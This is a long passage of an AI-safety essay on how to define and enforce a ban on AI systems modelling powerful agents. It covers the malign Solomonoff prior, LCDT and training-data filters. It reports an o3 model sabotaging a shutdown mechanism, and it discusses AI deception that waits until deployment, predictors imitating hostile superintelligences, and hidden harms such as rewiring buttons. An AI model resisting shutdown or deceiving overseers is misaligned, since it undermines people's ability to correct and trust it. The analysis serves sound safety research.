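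The verdict on a fictional villain changes if the modeller gives him an email account or treats fiction as fact. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could belong to an important book or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding details that only the real book would have, such as a date and a web address. For the ban, the modeller instead needs details that mark a text as fiction. It may model a cunning villain in a novel labelled as fiction, but a letter from him without that label might describe a real person.

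### A real system's next move

Suppose the shipping company's AI will bid for steel tomorrow, and the modeller wants to predict the bid. In this case the power portrayed and the competence shown have to match, because accurately predicting a skilled bidder requires comparable skill at bidding. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move a chess program makes could play chess as well as the program does.

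The tester should apply the four conditions to the real bidder, which has a bank account, and not to the text the modeller writes about it. If the bidder counts as a powerful agent, the modeller may use the share of past auctions the bidder won, but may not predict tomorrow's bid. The ban covers poor predictions too, because even a mistaken belief that the bidder will ruin the modeller could make the modeller withdraw from the auction.

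The villain and the bidder could therefore get different verdicts for the same sentence, "withdraw or I will ruin you", and a test based only on the words could not distinguish the two.

If the bidder's weights are public, the modeller can download them, add the bidder's instructions and records, and run a copy instead of building a separate model. The rule should count this as modelling the bidder. It shouldn't count using the same weights to translate invoices, because without the bidder's instructions and records, the copy wouldn't reveal what the bidder will do.

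### When the likeliest author is a more capable AI

A modeller may end up predicting a powerful AI even if nobody mentions one. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for an article on the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that "an AI writer" had written it. They use chess to explain the general problem. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional people, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, a modeller asked for excellent work becomes more likely to predict an AI's work.

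The danger is that the predicted AI may be hostile. Suppose somebody asks a predictor for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. The predictor assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that people will find one by then, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would publish a false solution to mislead readers. Given that a "solution" appears, a hostile author is about 100 times as likely as a human one, so the predictor will probably output what it predicts the superintelligence would write. If the request were for something people manage one year in ten, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favor of a human author.

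A predictor can do harm by imitating a malign superintelligence even if it isn't superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying his best to act like a malign superintelligence. This counts against judging a simulated character only by its competence. An imitation that falls below the draft rule's power threshold could still give harmful advice to operators who mistook it for an honest answer.

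The user could try to make a human author more likely by asking only about the near future, or by describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But neither request reduces the chance that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence. A predictor trained only on older data would assign this a lower probability, but it would also have less information. The user could also accept only proofs that a machine can check, but few useful answers can be given as proofs.

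Checking requests for the names of powerful agents isn't enough to enforce a modelling ban, because the request in this example names none. The ban has to cover any author that the modeller infers. A drafter may also have to set the bar for "seriously possible" as low as the example's 1 in 1,000 chance, since a hypothesis that starts out that unlikely can dominate once the request is strange enough.

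### Predicting itself, its copies and its successors

If the modeller exceeds the fixed power threshold, it may meet all four conditions itself. Its goals predict its behaviour, it adapts, and nothing else is better placed to influence what it does. Read literally, the draft rule would then forbid it from predicting its own choices, so it could hardly plan. For example, a modeller that copies a database tonight so it can switch to the new version tomorrow has to predict that it will make the switch. The rule therefore needs an exemption for the modeller's own planned actions.

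The exemption carries a risk because, as Hubinger and colleagues explain, a model that believes it is predicting its own output will be correct whatever it outputs. A modeller that predicts it will give in to a steelmaker's demand and then gives in is as accurate as one that predicts a refusal and refuses, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either. Its operators should therefore judge a plan by its results, not by whether the modeller carried it out as predicted. Hubinger and colleagues would like a model to continue any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it, but they are unsure whether training would produce that habit.

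A copy with the same weights, instructions and information is easy to predict, because the modeller can work out what it would do itself. But a copy that works for a rival company may have different goals. It is also unclear what a system would count as itself. Shanahan and colleagues list several things that a character trying to survive might protect: the hardware, the process that serves all users, the copy in one conversation, or a saved state that somebody could restore later.

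Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern to their copies. But the prompt about the only copy also resembles a scene from a film about a rogue computer, and on the view of Shanahan and colleagues, a model may just be continuing that story.

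A drafter shouldn't assume that a modeller and its copies are harmless to one another. A modeller that expects its copies to cooperate could settle on a joint plan with them without exchanging a message. The exemption could cover copies that work for the same operators on the same task, and the draft rule could treat the rest like any other system.

Successors are more dangerous to model. A more capable successor is more powerful than the modeller, so it meets the power condition even if the modeller is weak. It doesn't exist yet, so it can influence the modeller only through what the modeller expects of it, as the distant aliens would. For example, a modeller might expect its successor to favour systems that helped to preserve a certain goal, and so start protecting that goal during training.

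Banning such predictions would hamper a modeller that helps build its successor, because it couldn't forecast how a change in training would affect the new system's choices. People could instead run the new system themselves and give the modeller summary figures, such as the system's error rate on each kind of task.

Drafters also have to decide when the modeller becomes its own successor. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI system to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one, because developers may gradually change its weights, instructions and memory. Drafters could end the exemption for self-prediction at the next change to the weights. The modeller could then plan tomorrow's work, but it wouldn't be allowed to predict what it would choose after retraining.

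## Using the definition inside a prior or a world model

The draft rule forbids the modeller to predict certain entities. But an AI might rely on such predictions without anyone asking for them, because its basic learning method may favour explanations that contain powerful agents. To prevent this, a drafter could build the definition into the AI's prior, so that the AI gives those explanations little or no weight. The drafter could instead build it into the AI's world model, its picture of what causes what, and change how the AI uses that picture to make decisions.

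### Solomonoff induction

The debate about priors mostly concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so the probability of a string of observations x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Suppose the observations are 0101 and only two programs fit. One has 5 bits and repeats 01 for ever, and the other has 9 bits and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next digit is 0 with probability 16/17, or 94 per cent.

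*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more general definition, in which a hypothesis may assign probabilities instead of printing one fixed string. If a computable process generates the observations, the method's predictions become accurate given enough data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that a program's length depends on the programming language, so different languages give different priors. No scientist or AI system could use the prior, because nobody can compute it exactly. Alignment researchers study it as a simplified picture of any learner that prefers simple explanations.

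### Christiano's argument that the prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs might take control of the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument. A program's weight depends only on its length, not on how long it runs, so a very short program gets a large weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. If they discover that their physical laws are simple, they can infer that their universe has some weight in other people's priors. They could then work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read off as its output, and write messages there. For a long time, the messages would correctly predict what somebody in our universe observes. When an important decision depended on the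 next prediction, the beings would change that prediction to suit themselves.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Programmers have written the game in as little as 6 bytes. A starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life might take 8 more, and a rule for reading the output 2 more, for a total of 16. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu thinks it would take at least a million bytes to describe the observations of somebody using this prior for an important decision, so the alien universe would be a small part of any program that fitted them.

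A program that simulates our own universe and reads off the right camera also has to specify where the camera is. The beings may need fewer bits to do this because they care only about important decisions, and only about people whose programming language makes the beings' universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring all other cases, the beings could give the remaining ones 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

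Suppose the honest program needs 500 bits for the laws of physics and 300 to locate the camera, while the alien program needs 510 for its universe and output rule and 260 for the camera. The alien program is 30 bits shorter in total, so it has about a billion times the weight. As long as the two programs predict the same observations, no evidence can change that ratio.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly for years and then cheats need not be longer than one that never cheats. The beings it simulates decide to cheat on their own, so the program needn't specify the cheating, just as the program for a universe like ours needn't mention chess.

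### How seriously to take it

*response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the beings couldn't know where to write. In the standard formal model of a computer, the machine works on internal tapes and prints on a separate output tape, which doesn't affect the internal ones. Beings who live on the internal tapes therefore can't find out which parts of their world the machine prints. The critic's example has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, or about 10^38 combinations. Christiano answers in the comments that most combinations print nothing that anyone could control, so the beings can ignore them and send the same message through many of the others at once. An honest program has the same difficulty, since very few output rules would pick out one old camera on Earth. He is right that only the comparison between the beings' difficulty and the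 honest program's matters, but neither side can calculate it.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), raises a different problem. The beings could influence Solomonoff's prior, but nobody can compute it, so they can't simulate anyone using it and wouldn't understand it well enough to benefit. They could simulate people using a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence that approximation, because a practical method would favour fast programs and a program that simulates a universe for billions of years is extremely slow. A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose between them without building a copy of the government. That seems right for rough influence, but the argument needs beings who can also predict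 our observations accurately for years.

Wyeth moved from scepticism to partial agreement in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He was persuaded because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. It therefore assigns a low probability to getting its data from a robot rather than from the middle of a star, and the hypothesis that aliens simulate only decision-makers makes the robot somewhat less improbable. But the argument requires the aliens' universe to be simple and to produce life fairly quickly, and the aliens to care about other universes and have enormous computing power to spare. The alien hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

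A different prior might not remove the danger. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) contends that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. A review printed under Xu's post agrees and lists what the argument requires: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would run simulations. An AI with all of these could arrive by ordinary reasoning at the story of the box built by hostile aliens, though no experiment bears on any of these claims.

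### What the test would have to detect

To use the draft rule in a prior, a designer needs a test for whether a powerful agent is shaping each program's output. The designer could then remove the flagged programs from the prior or penalise them. A penalty of k bits multiplies a program's weight by 2^(−k), so on Xu's guesses, cancelling the aliens' advantage would take about 40 bits. Unlike a removed program, a penalised one can recover if it keeps predicting better than its rivals.

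The test can't find agents just by reading the program's text. A 16-byte program for the Game of Life doesn't mention aliens, which appear only after it has run for an immense time. The test also can't remove every program that contains a powerful agent, because that would remove the correct program, which simulates our own universe, including its steelmakers, armies and AI systems.

The test should therefore focus on the draft rule's influence condition, which is whether an agent shapes the output in order to sway the modeller. This condition is still too broad, because the modeller's operators also choose their words to influence the modeller. An exemption for real operators would be easy to write, but the aliens could simulate those operators and alter what they type at the crucial moment. The test would have to distinguish a message that an operator wrote from an identical message that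 an alien wanted the simulated operator to write.

### Why no test can work on every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what the program outputs for each input. Examples of such properties are printing a threat and printing the same text as the honest program.

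For example, suppose a program searches for whole numbers, positive or negative, that solve an equation such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, and simulates a hostile alien only if it finds a solution. To tell whether the program ever simulates the alien, a test would have to determine whether the equation has a solution. (This one does, but mathematicians didn't find one until 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits.) A test that worked on every program could therefore determine whether each polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can do this for all such equations.

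Rice's theorem by itself covers only a program's outputs, but whether the program contains an agent also depends on how it produces them. A program that looks up stored answers could print the same text as one that simulates an alien. But the equation example also covers how the program works internally, because trying numbers one after another involves no agent on any reasonable definition.

The result rules out a test that classifies every program correctly, but a test can still classify many programs correctly and return "unknown" for the rest.

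### Why running the test may break the ban

The other obstacle remains even for programs that are easy to classify. Calculating MEG requires working out what an agent pursuing a candidate goal would do. If the goal is "get the modeller to change its output", the answer may include the agent's threat. The adaptation test has the same defect. A modeller that ran either test on an alien would derive the alien's demand while checking whether it was allowed to model the alien.

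The leak is smaller for a steelmaker because the modeller could score the company using only its past prices. But the policy that best fits those prices also predicts next quarter's prices. The modeller could keep the score and delete the policy, though it could rebuild the policy whenever that seemed useful.

### Time limits

A designer can escape Rice's theorem by considering only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain number of steps. In principle, running such a program to the end can then settle any question about it. A commenter under Wyeth's post defends induction limited in this way and says that it keeps the main guarantee of the unlimited version. Its total error exceeds that of any fast predictor it includes by at most that predictor's length in bits.

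Another commenter replied that simulating our universe is far too slow to meet the time limit, so the true hypothesis would be excluded. The dominant program might then be an efficient predictor with its own goals, which could predict accurately until a false prediction served those goals. The defender pointed out that scientists also use fast approximations instead of full simulations. That addresses the worry about accuracy, but a guarantee on total error still allows one disastrous mistake at a well-chosen moment.

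A gentler version, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. Each doubling of the time adds one bit, so a universe that runs for 2^100 steps before anyone in it makes a useful prediction incurs a penalty of 100 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 that its inhabitants might gain. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that this is enough. A program could reason in general terms about what aliens would probably want without simulating them, and such a program might be both short and fast.

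Time limits also do nothing about the circularity. Watching everything a program does means running whatever is inside it.

### Rejecting whatever nobody can clear

A stricter prior would keep only programs that come with a proof that they contain no powerful agent. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the test is allowed to reject harmless programs. The proof might also avoid the circularity, for example by showing that a program uses too little memory to hold anything capable of planning, without working out what any planner would do.

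How much this prior worsens predictions depends on the subject. Suppose the shortest cleared program that predicts the tides is 50 bits longer than the best discarded one and equally accurate. The guarantee on total error then worsens by a fixed 50 bits, which hardly matters over years of data. For an operator's emails, there may be no equally accurate program that anyone can clear. If the best cleared program does a tenth of a bit worse on every character, the loss reaches 1,000 bits after 10,000 characters and keeps growing. This prior would suit an AI that designs materials but not one that has to understand instructions.

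### Crude stand-ins

The prior could penalise easily measured features that simulated agents probably need, such as long running times or large memories, instead of calculating a score. *Some problems with making induction benign* reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign without weight sharing, which means using the same parameters at several places in a network. Without it, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, so a long computation needs a long description, and a short program cannot unfold into a universe. But today's language models reuse the same parameters for every word they process, so ruling out weight sharing would exclude the systems that developers are building. Milder restrictions would face the substitute problem, since the learner would search for programs that do the same work without the penalised feature.

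Some proposals don't need a definition of an agent. Xu suggests making the prior's programming language depend on precise historical data, so that distant beings couldn't tell which prior to target without simulating our history in great detail. This might fail if some of them could run that simulation. Another idea is for the AI to stop and ask whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. But if the honest program has only a billionth of the alien program's weight, as in the earlier example, the AI would have to consider every hypothesis with at least a billionth of the leader's weight. At least one of these would nearly always disagree with the leader, so the AI would nearly always stop.

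### A separate checker

The circularity arises because the modeller runs the test itself. A separate system could run it instead and give the modeller only a "yes" or "no" for each program. The modeller would learn whether a program contains a powerful agent, but not what the agent wants. A ban on predicting choices allows the modeller to know that an agent is present.

Using a checker to apply the definition works only if the modeller can't choose which programs it checks. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of about a million possible demands, so a modeller that could submit slightly different programs and compare the verdicts could reconstruct the forbidden model. People or a fixed procedure should choose the programs, and the checker should give only one answer about each.

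The checker would also have to be extremely accurate. In the example where the alien program has about a billion times the weight of the honest one, suppose that this weight is spread over many similar programs and the checker removes all but a millionth of it. The remaining alien programs would still have about 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. The checker's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because aliens who expected a test would try to make their programs pass it.

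Finally, the checker faces the same danger the ban was meant to protect the modeller from. If it examines an alien in detail, it may work out a threat against itself, such as "answer no or suffer". Its designers could reduce the risk by giving it no goals beyond its task and no further use for what it finds. Its one-bit output limits what it can do for an alien, but that bit is what the alien most needs. The checker may also create a mind that can be wronged, which neither a short answer nor good security would prevent. It still seems the best option for entities on Earth, where the programs can be small and human auditors could act as the checker. For distant aliens, discarding whatever can't be cleared is safer, because nobody has to examine the aliens.

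### LCDT, a decision rule that relies on agent labels

The 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposed LCDT, which changes how an AI makes decisions but not its prior. LCDT is meant to prevent deception without having to define it. An AI that doesn't believe its actions can affect other agents has no reason to deceive them. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the post, also worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

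LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". Ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best expected consequences according to a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. LCDT needs a graph that labels every node that is an agent's decision. Before choosing, the AI follows every path from its own decision to another agent's decision and cuts the last arrow on each. It treats its own future decisions the same way. Each cut removes an input to the other agent's decision, so the AI replaces that input with a fixed guess about what it would itself do. It then picks the best action according to the edited graph.

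Suppose the modeller can publish an honest forecast of the steel market, worth 10 to it, or one that flatters a steelmaker, worth 8. The steelmaker then decides whether to give the modeller a discount worth 5. The graph has an arrow from the forecast to the steelmaker's decision, and arrows from both to the modeller's utility. LCDT cuts the first of these arrows. If the fixed guess is that the modeller is equally likely to publish either forecast, the chance of a discount becomes 50 per cent, the average of 10 and 90 per cent.

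| | Honest forecast | Flattering forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the forecast itself | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of a discount, all arrows intact | 10% | 90% |
| Expected utility under CDT | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Chance of a discount after the cut | 50% | 50% |
| Expected utility under LCDT | 12.5 | 10.5 |

CDT recommends flattery and LCDT recommends honesty. A different guess wouldn't change this. If the modeller assumed a 20 per cent chance that it would flatter, the chance of a discount would be 26 per cent after either forecast, which would add 1.3 to each. The guess would matter only if the discount were worth more after one forecast than after the other.

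The same cut would protect the modeller against threats. In the box built by hostile aliens, an LCDT modeller would consider punishment equally likely whatever it wrote, so it would expect to gain nothing by complying. Unlike a modelling ban, LCDT lets the modeller keep an accurate model of the steelmaker and continue improving it, because the cuts apply only while the modeller is making a decision.

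The LCDT post tests the theory on a problem about deception. An AI can't tell whether it is in training, with an overseer watching, or already in use. At each step it can cooperate or defect, and the problem ends once it defects. The reward for defecting is 1 during training and 4 in use, so an AI that reasons about the overseer will sometimes cooperate in the hope of defecting later. An LCDT agent thinks it can't affect what the overseer does, so it always defects, and the developers see this behavior while they can still fix it.

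LCDT also removes the AI's incentive to change its later decisions by rewriting itself, since the AI cuts the arrows to those decisions too. This partly provides the reflective stability that Yudkowsky wanted for an exclusion. But the AI is indifferent to keeping its own rules, so any small advantage from changing them could lead it to do so.

### Where the labels come from

The protection disappears if the labels are wrong. The post concedes that an AI that modelled a human as a set of moving parts, none of them an agent, would be free to deceive that human. The rival company's AI, for example, has a fixed rule to wipe the modeller's backups. If a tester looked at that AI alone and decided it wasn't an agent, the arrow from the modeller's choice to the loss of the backups would stay, and the modeller would give in.

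One hope in the post is that a large language model might learn the concept of an agent by itself, because so much human writing depends on it. The post also suggests training the AI to imitate how people take the intentional stance. People tend to see agents where there are none, so most mistakes would be false alarms. For LCDT, a false alarm means that the modeller ignores a way of affecting the world. For example, if the modeller labelled a thermostat as an agent, it would see no point in adjusting the thermostat to change the room's temperature.

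A commenter also noted that a learned model may not represent agents and objects separately. One node might represent a whole factory floor, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Labelling that node as an agent would stop the AI from taking into account its own effect on the vases, so someone would have to split the node first.

### Actions that affect everyone

LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. As the post acknowledges, an LCDT agent can't even ask a human to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking changes what the human does. For the same reason, if a person rates its answers, it is indifferent between right and wrong ones.

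A critic in the comments argued that the problem is much broader, because nearly every action affects what some agent can do. Suppose an LCDT agent is deciding whether to burn somebody's kite. The owner can't fly a burnt kite, but the agent has to assume that burning it won't affect the owner's decision to fly it. The agent could then be 99 per cent sure that the kite is gone and 80 per cent sure that the owner is still flying it. To avoid this contradiction, it would have to believe that burning the kite does nothing, and that the same is true of almost all its other actions.

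Hubinger accepted the contradiction. He replied that it arises only when the AI makes a decision, so the AI can still learn normally, and that it doesn't prevent the AI from doing useful work. The critic answered that such an AI would accept any amount of harm to other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would carry on. Hubinger accepted this too, because LCDT is meant only to ensure that an AI misbehaves in use if and only if it misbehaves in training. It isn't meant to make the AI good. Developers would see the AI delete itself during training and could correct it.

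That answer deals well with deception but is weaker for harms that developers don't notice. Another example in the comments shows how these could arise. The AI expects a person to press button A, so it rewires the buttons to make A do what B used to do. This changes the effect of the person's decision without influencing the decision itself, which LCDT allows. The reply was that the AI would have no reason to hide the rewiring. The critic pointed out that if developers correct every case they find, the cases that remain will be the ones they can't see.

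### Simulating people without running an agent

The main use Hubinger proposed for LCDT avoids most of these drawbacks. The AI would imitate HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. It would earn utility for giving the answer HCH would give. It can change its own answer without going through any other agent, so the cuts don't interfere, and it has no incentive to alter the people it imitates to make them easier to predict.

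The critic's strongest objection is about how the AI would produce the imitation. To imitate people accurately, the AI has to build and adjust some kind of simulation of them. If the simulation responds to every question exactly as a person would, it is as much an agent as the person by any test based on behaviour. If the test classifies the simulation as an agent, the AI believes that it can't affect what the simulation does, so it can't sensibly improve it. If the test classifies the simulation as a non-agent, the test is too narrow, because it would also classify a real person described in the same way as a non-agent.

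Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern, but replied that it arises only if the AI runs an agent inside itself, not merely because it aims to imitate one. An LCDT agent would try to predict people by non-agentic means, which might be safer than simulating them. But he conceded that it might be impossible to do this efficiently. He also thought the AI would need to break its own decision into separate computations and know which of them to label as agents. He hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for inferring causal structure, would help with this.

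The critic still objected that even if the AI never aims to create an agent, one may appear as a side effect of some adjustment to the simulation, and the AI would then reason badly about it. The critic also doubted that an AI could be completely indifferent to its influence on agents and still reliably avoid creating them. The critic accepted that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected the result to be too broken to do anything useful.

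Hubinger later defended LCDT more narrowly, as a demonstration that specifying this kind of short-sighted AI is no harder than defining an agent. Even if he is right, someone still has to supply that definition, and it has to work for parts of the AI's own computation as well as for steelmakers and states.

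## Using the definition in a filter or a probe

A language model's prior is spread across billions of parameters, so developers can't edit it directly. They can instead use a filter to remove unwanted documents from the training data, and a probe to check what the model represents when it runs. Developers train both tools on examples that people have labelled, so someone has to turn the draft rule into instructions that a labeller can follow.

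### Labelling instructions for text

A labeller looking at a web page can't apply the draft rule's four conditions, because scoring a steelmaker's goals, for example, takes years of price records, and measuring its power requires an agreed default. It makes more sense for specialists to test the entities and keep a dated list of those the rule covers. Labellers would then judge only whether each document would help a reader predict how something on the list will respond to what others do.

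| Document | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly steel prices since 1990 | Keep | Statistics about a market |
| Minutes of a large steelmaker's board as it decides how to answer a rival's price cut | Remove | Explains a covered company's choices |
| An interview in which a minister says how her government would react to sanctions | Remove | Explains an existing state's choices |
| A history of Roman diplomacy | Keep | The Roman Empire can't influence the modeller |
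| A log of an AI system bargaining over a contract | Remove if the system is on the list | Shows how the system responds to offers |
| A novel about a cunning villain | Keep if the text is clearly fiction | The villain can do nothing outside the book |
| A study of antibiotic resistance in bacteria | Keep | Bacteria can't represent the modeller |

Many documents mix both kinds of content. An article about steel prices may include one paragraph in which a chief executive explains how she would respond to a tariff. Deleting only that paragraph keeps the price data but takes more work than deleting the whole article.

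The list also goes out of date. A start-up too small to be on it this year may control a large data centre next year, after the model has read the founders' interviews. A filter on training data can therefore cover only the entities that were powerful when training began.

*Position* (2026) explains that keyword lists can remove specific facts or events, but that removing an abstract concept takes a trained classifier. "How a powerful agent makes choices" is an abstract concept, so filtering it out would take a classifier. *Position* also warns that alignment techniques can serve censors. That warning applies here, since a government that wanted to hide how it reacts to pressure could use a filter that deletes every account of it.

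At least one developer currently uses much coarser filters than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal data from a model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

### What filtering has achieved

Some of the best evidence that filtering can keep a model ignorant comes from research on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They deleted every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. For the final stage of training, a strict version of the filter deleted every matching document, or 9.4 per cent of the total.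 A milder version used a small classifier to review the matches and deleted only 5 per cent.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted relearning it well through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as existing methods of suppressing knowledge after training could withstand.

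O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of biology questions, so they didn't have to define their target. They acknowledge that drawing a precise boundary usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. The questions come from a larger collection of tests and text that cost over $200,000 to make. A developer enforcing a modelling ban would have to pay for a similar collection and also decide where the boundary lies.

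Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built a filter closer to the one a ban would need. It removed most text about AI systems from the training data of another set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filter deleted any document that contained a term such as the name of an AI company, "large language models" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in a film. It also deleted documents that combined one of 128 terms for intelligent entities, such as "robot", with a negative word such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". They designed the filter to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of non-human intelligences in conflict with people while deleting less than a tenth of the text. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 7.9 per cent in a later stage.

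Such a list would enforce the draft rule badly. One document it flagged is mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, followed by a few lines about war with another intelligent species. The list also includes "transformer", the name of a neural network design, so it would presumably remove a page about electricity substations. It could also let through a story about a friendly robot that bargains brilliantly, as long as the story contained none of the negative words.

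The researchers told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one in thousands of short scenarios. In scenarios based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. In scenarios based on a textbook, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. After both models were trained further to follow instructions, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability and the unfiltered model 0.49. The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

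These results show that a developer can remove a tenth of the text without much loss of general ability. The scenarios tested how the model itself would act, so they don't show whether filtering made it worse at predicting AI systems. It may have behaved better only because it had fewer bad examples to imitate. Tice and colleagues also found that adding text worked better than removing it. When they added synthetic stories of AI systems behaving well, about 1 per cent of the training text, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. A developer enforcing a modelling ban couldn't easily use this method, because the stories give the model more practice at predicting AI systems' behaviour.

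O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as writing toxic text. Predicting a steelmaker's choices probably draws on both specific facts and a general skill. Deleting the board's minutes from the training data would remove facts about the firm's habits. But the model can learn how to guess what people want by reading almost any novel or email, and no filter could remove all of those. A filter meant to stop an AI from modeling distant aliens could remove only the essays that speculate about them, and a capable AI might reconstruct the reasoning by itself.

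### Error rates when the target is rare

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents and the ban covers 1,000 of them. The filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not covered | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 50 covered documents and flags 10,940, of which only about 9 per cent are covered. Harmless documents outnumber covered ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The 1 per cent of harmless text lost this way would probably be concentrated in business news, diplomacy and recent history, which the modeller needs for the forecasts it is still allowed to make. Losing the same amount at random might not matter.

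The developer could add a second classifier to review the flagged documents. If it kept the flag on 98 per cent of the covered ones and removed it from 90 per cent of the others, 1,930 flags would remain, and 48 per cent of them would be correct. The review would clear 8,991 harmless documents but miss 19 more covered ones (69 instead of 50), so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 473 times as much harm as a false alarm.

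The 9 per cent figure also depends on how common the target is. If the ban covered 100,000 of the million documents, as it might if it included states and large companies, 91 per cent of the filter's flags would be correct. The filter would also miss 5,000 covered documents and delete over a tenth of the text. Real training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. At the original rates, the filter would leave 25,000 covered documents in a set of 500 million.

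A developer who wants to know whether a filter helps should compare it with random deletion. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) made this comparison for filters on fine-tuning data. In one test with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on the full data raised a score for misaligned behaviour by 0.13, and randomly deleting half the data raised it by 0.21. Filtering with an ordinary classifier held the rise to 0.12, and a classifier with forecasts of which data would cause trouble held it to 0.09. Even the best result's margin of error overlapped the result for no filtering, so the test doesn't clearly show that filtering helps.

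### What the model can infer from the remaining text

Even a filter that makes no errors leaves clues in the remaining documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained language models on documents that each gave only a small hint about a hidden fact. One model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, although no document said so. Similarly, a modeller could use customers' invoices and rivals' annual reports to learn how a steelmaker reacts to price cuts, even if the filter had removed everything the steelmaker published.

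*UnUnlearning* (2024) makes the same point about reasoning. A model that has never read the recipe for a bomb can still derive it if it knows enough chemistry and someone describes the properties the bomb should have. This is the mathematician's problem with 333 on a larger scale. *UnUnlearning* adds that it is hard to foresee which harmless facts will combine into a forbidden one, so a labeller judging documents one at a time can't prevent this.

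A model can also reproduce exact wording that was removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed texts that a model could recite and trained a new model without them. The new model could still complete some of the removed texts word for word, even though none of its training documents shared a run of words of a chosen length with them. Stricter filters reduced the share of removed texts it could complete, but not to zero.

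The model can also read the missing information after training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions with a passage containing the answer, and the models answered well. A modeller with web access could look up a steelmaker's history in the same way. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped the models from using the passages. But every defence the researchers tried, including circuit breaking, failed when they combined a passage with further training on the subject.

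A ban would therefore also need filters on the modeller's queries and outputs. These could remove a steelmaker's board minutes from search results and block a sentence that predicts its next price. A probe is meant to detect predictions that the modeller makes but never writes down, which filters can't catch.

### How a probe works

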